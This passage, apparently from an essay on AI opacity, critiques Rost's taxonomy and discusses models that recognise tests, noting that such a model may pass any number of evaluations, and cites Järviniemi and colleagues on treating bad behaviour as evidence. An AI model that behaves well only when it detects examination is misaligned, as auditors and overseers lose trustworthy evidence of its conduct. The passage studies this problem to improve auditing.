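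Missing theory and lack of access can therefore explain why testers don't know how such a model will behave, so no fifth cause is needed. Rost has a good reason to count adversarial opacity separately, because Rost classifies forms of opacity partly by whether disclosure would solve them. But disclosure doesn't solve missing theory in general either. Publishing the weights of the network that did clock arithmetic would not have explained how it worked, even though that network could not respond to its examiners.

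Rost also proposes that opacity changes from secrecy to these harder forms as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. This is a hypothesis based on one person's assessment of six cases, and Rost states what would count against it, including a highly capable system that disclosure could make transparent. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report comes close to such a case, since Parliament could learn more about some of the world's most capable models by reading it. Rost allows that one system can have several forms of opacity at once, so secrecy may still matter even where disclosure can't solve everything.

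These models are different because examining them affects the evidence. More tests normally make hidden failures easier to find, but a model that recognises tests may pass any number of them. In addition to the four diagnostic questions, an auditor should therefore ask whether examining the system changes what it does. Good behaviour is weak evidence if the model probably recognised the test, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation, partly because some models say this during real use too.
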